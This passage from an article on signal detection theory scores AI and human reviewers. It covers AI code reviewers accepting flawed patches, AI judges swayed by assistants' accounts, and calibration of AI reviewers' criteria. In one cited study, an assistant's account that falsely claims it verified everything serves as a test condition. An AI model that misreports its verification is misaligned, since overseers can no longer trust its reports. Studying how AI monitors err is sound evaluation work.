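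In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), AI reviewers examined code patches that looked plausible but were wrong. Haiku, one of Anthropic's Claude models, accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, and 16 of those reviews described the defect. The signal detection formulas count all 28 as misses. But a reviewer that sees the defect and still accepts the patch may simply have a poor idea of what should block a patch. Clearer instructions might fix that, but they would not help a reviewer that didn't see the defect.

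Uncertain answer keys are a harder problem. If the key comes from other people's reviews, a reviewer who notices something they missed will be scored as making a false alarm. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals and judged 82% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. A key built from the human reviews would have counted all of these points as false alarms. The code-review experiment had a related problem. Most false alarms there concerned behaviour that the official fix shared, so either the reviewer objected to something harmless or the official fix was also imperfect.

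Errors in the key usually lower d'. If 5% of the outputs on a "verified clean" list are in fact faulty, Inspector A's false-alarm rate appears to be 8.8% and d' falls to 2.20, the same as when the analyst treats live outputs as clean. Sensitive reviewers' scores fall the most because they flag more of the hidden errors. An analyst can limit the damage by sending every disputed false alarm to an expert who does not know which reviewer raised it. Testing the scorer also helps. Kwon gave the system that judged the reviewers' claims 12 invented claims and 12 real ones, and it rejected all the invented claims and kept 11 of the real ones. A test this small cannot rule out a moderate error rate, but it would reveal a scorer that was badly wrong.

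### Finding errors and recognising AI work

Many experiments test whether people can tell that an AI made a text, an image or a remark. They often also report d', but their signal is AI authorship rather than a defect. A flawless letter written by an AI is a signal in those experiments but a clean item for a reviewer, so recognizing AI work and finding defects in it need separate tests.

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put undisclosed AI agents into small groups that worked together by text chat. Afterwards, 786 participants judged whether each teammate was a human or an AI. They labeled 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human teammates as AI, which gives a d' of 0.12, with an interval that includes zero. The participants almost entirely failed to tell the two apart, but this result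 doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong statement by an AI teammate.

Participants in the experiment could answer "not sure", and did so in 16% of their judgements. In the published rates, those answers count as failures to say "AI". Leaving them out would raise both rates, to 38% and 33%, and hardly change d', but it would make participants look noticeably less reluctant to say "AI". A reviewer's "not sure" is best scored as a middle rating, which adds a point to the ROC curve.

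Training for this kind of task can change either sensitivity or response bias. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on the flaws of AI-generated images. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% interval 2.7 to 15.4). Accuracy on real photographs rose by about 14 points, so the analysts made fewer false alarms. Since half the images were real, accuracy on the AI-generated ones must have risen by roughly 4 points. That would mean the analysts became better at telling the two apart, rather than just more willing to say "AI". In some earlier studies that Kamali and colleagues cite, training helped people spot fakes but also made them doubt real pictures.

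Anyone who trains reviewers could copy part of this design. Half the analysts saw one set of 40 images before the lesson and another set after it, and the other half saw them in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between the sets could not look like an effect of training. But no group judged both sets without the lesson, so practice may account for some of the gain, as it might have at the glassworks.

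### Scoring AI reviewers

Companies increasingly use one AI system to check another, and the same scores apply to an AI reviewer. An AI reviewer is easier to test than a person because it can judge thousands of seeded outputs in a day. Studies differ in which response they treat as positive, and this choice reverses the sign of c but does not change d'. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), a test of 14 AI judges that assess answers about images, counts accepting a correct answer as a hit, so a low c means that the judge accepts readily. In inspection, where rejection is the positive response, the same behaviour gives a high c.

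*Beyond Accuracy* scores rejections as inspectors would, and shows what accuracy alone can hide. Five AI models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, such as low prices and good food and service. Each of 19 tasks had a correct recommendation and one that broke a single requirement, and a customer review that exposed the error was always on screen. The account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation varied from none to a detailed report in which it claimed to have verified everything. The pooled results below are from the condition where the reviews did not identify the restaurant they described.

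| Account shown to the AI reviewer | H | F | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 | 80% |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 | 75% |
| Detailed steps | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 | 70% |
| Detailed steps and a false claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 | 70% |

A convincing account made the reviewers more suspicious, and they rejected more sound recommendations. The effect was strong in three models and slight in two others, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The worst affected, Qwen3-Next-80B, rejected 58% of the sound recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described cut that 96% to 65%.

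*Beyond Accuracy* concludes that the accounts moved the criterion and left d' about the same. The criterion certainly moved, but the evidence about d' is weak because the reviewers caught almost every error. Each row has 285 faulty recommendations, and with no misses the log-linear correction sets the hit rate at 99.8%, which gives a d' of 2.67. A single miss would have lowered it to 2.31. More sensitive reviewers would have had the same hit rate, so harder errors are needed to show whether sensitivity changed.

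The 285 judgements also carry less information than their number suggests, because they came from only 19 tasks, each judged three times by five models. The two Opus models gave a different verdict in one of the three runs in only about 1% of cases, so repeating the question added almost no information about them. The 57 judgements from either model should therefore count as closer to 19. If such a model had Inspector A's rates, the standard error of d' would be about 0.34 with 57 independent items and 0.59 with 19. The analysis in *Beyond Accuracy* allows for this by treating the task as the unit. Putting repeated runs into the formula as separate items would make the intervals far too narrow.

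Whether the detailed account is worth showing also depends on the real error rate. *Beyond Accuracy* calculates that, when half of the outputs are faulty, it is worth showing only if a miss costs at least 15 times as much as a false alarm. If only 5% are faulty and the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, that figure rises to about 285, because there are many more sound outputs to reject by mistake.

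AI reviewers can respond too strongly or too weakly to a stated error rate. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and told them how common each kind was. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, shifted their judgement less than the information warranted, as sluggish inspectors do. Most models trained further to act as assistants shifted it too far. An engineer who wants an AI reviewer to use the best criterion therefore has to measure the criterion it uses, because putting the error rate in its instructions is not enough.

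Confidence ratings can reveal an AI reviewer's sensitivity when its verdicts do not. In pilot work for the same paper, Laubrock asked four commercial models to judge short chat messages. None labelled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI. But the confidence ratings of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave areas under the ROC curve between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the wording of the question. The model could partly tell the messages apart, but its cut-off for answering "AI" was so high that its verdicts barely reflected this. An engineer could improve such a reviewer by applying a lower cut-off to its ratings. This would not work for Qwen3-Next-80B in the restaurant tasks, where the model's average confidence was nearly the same when it wrongly rejected a sound recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9).
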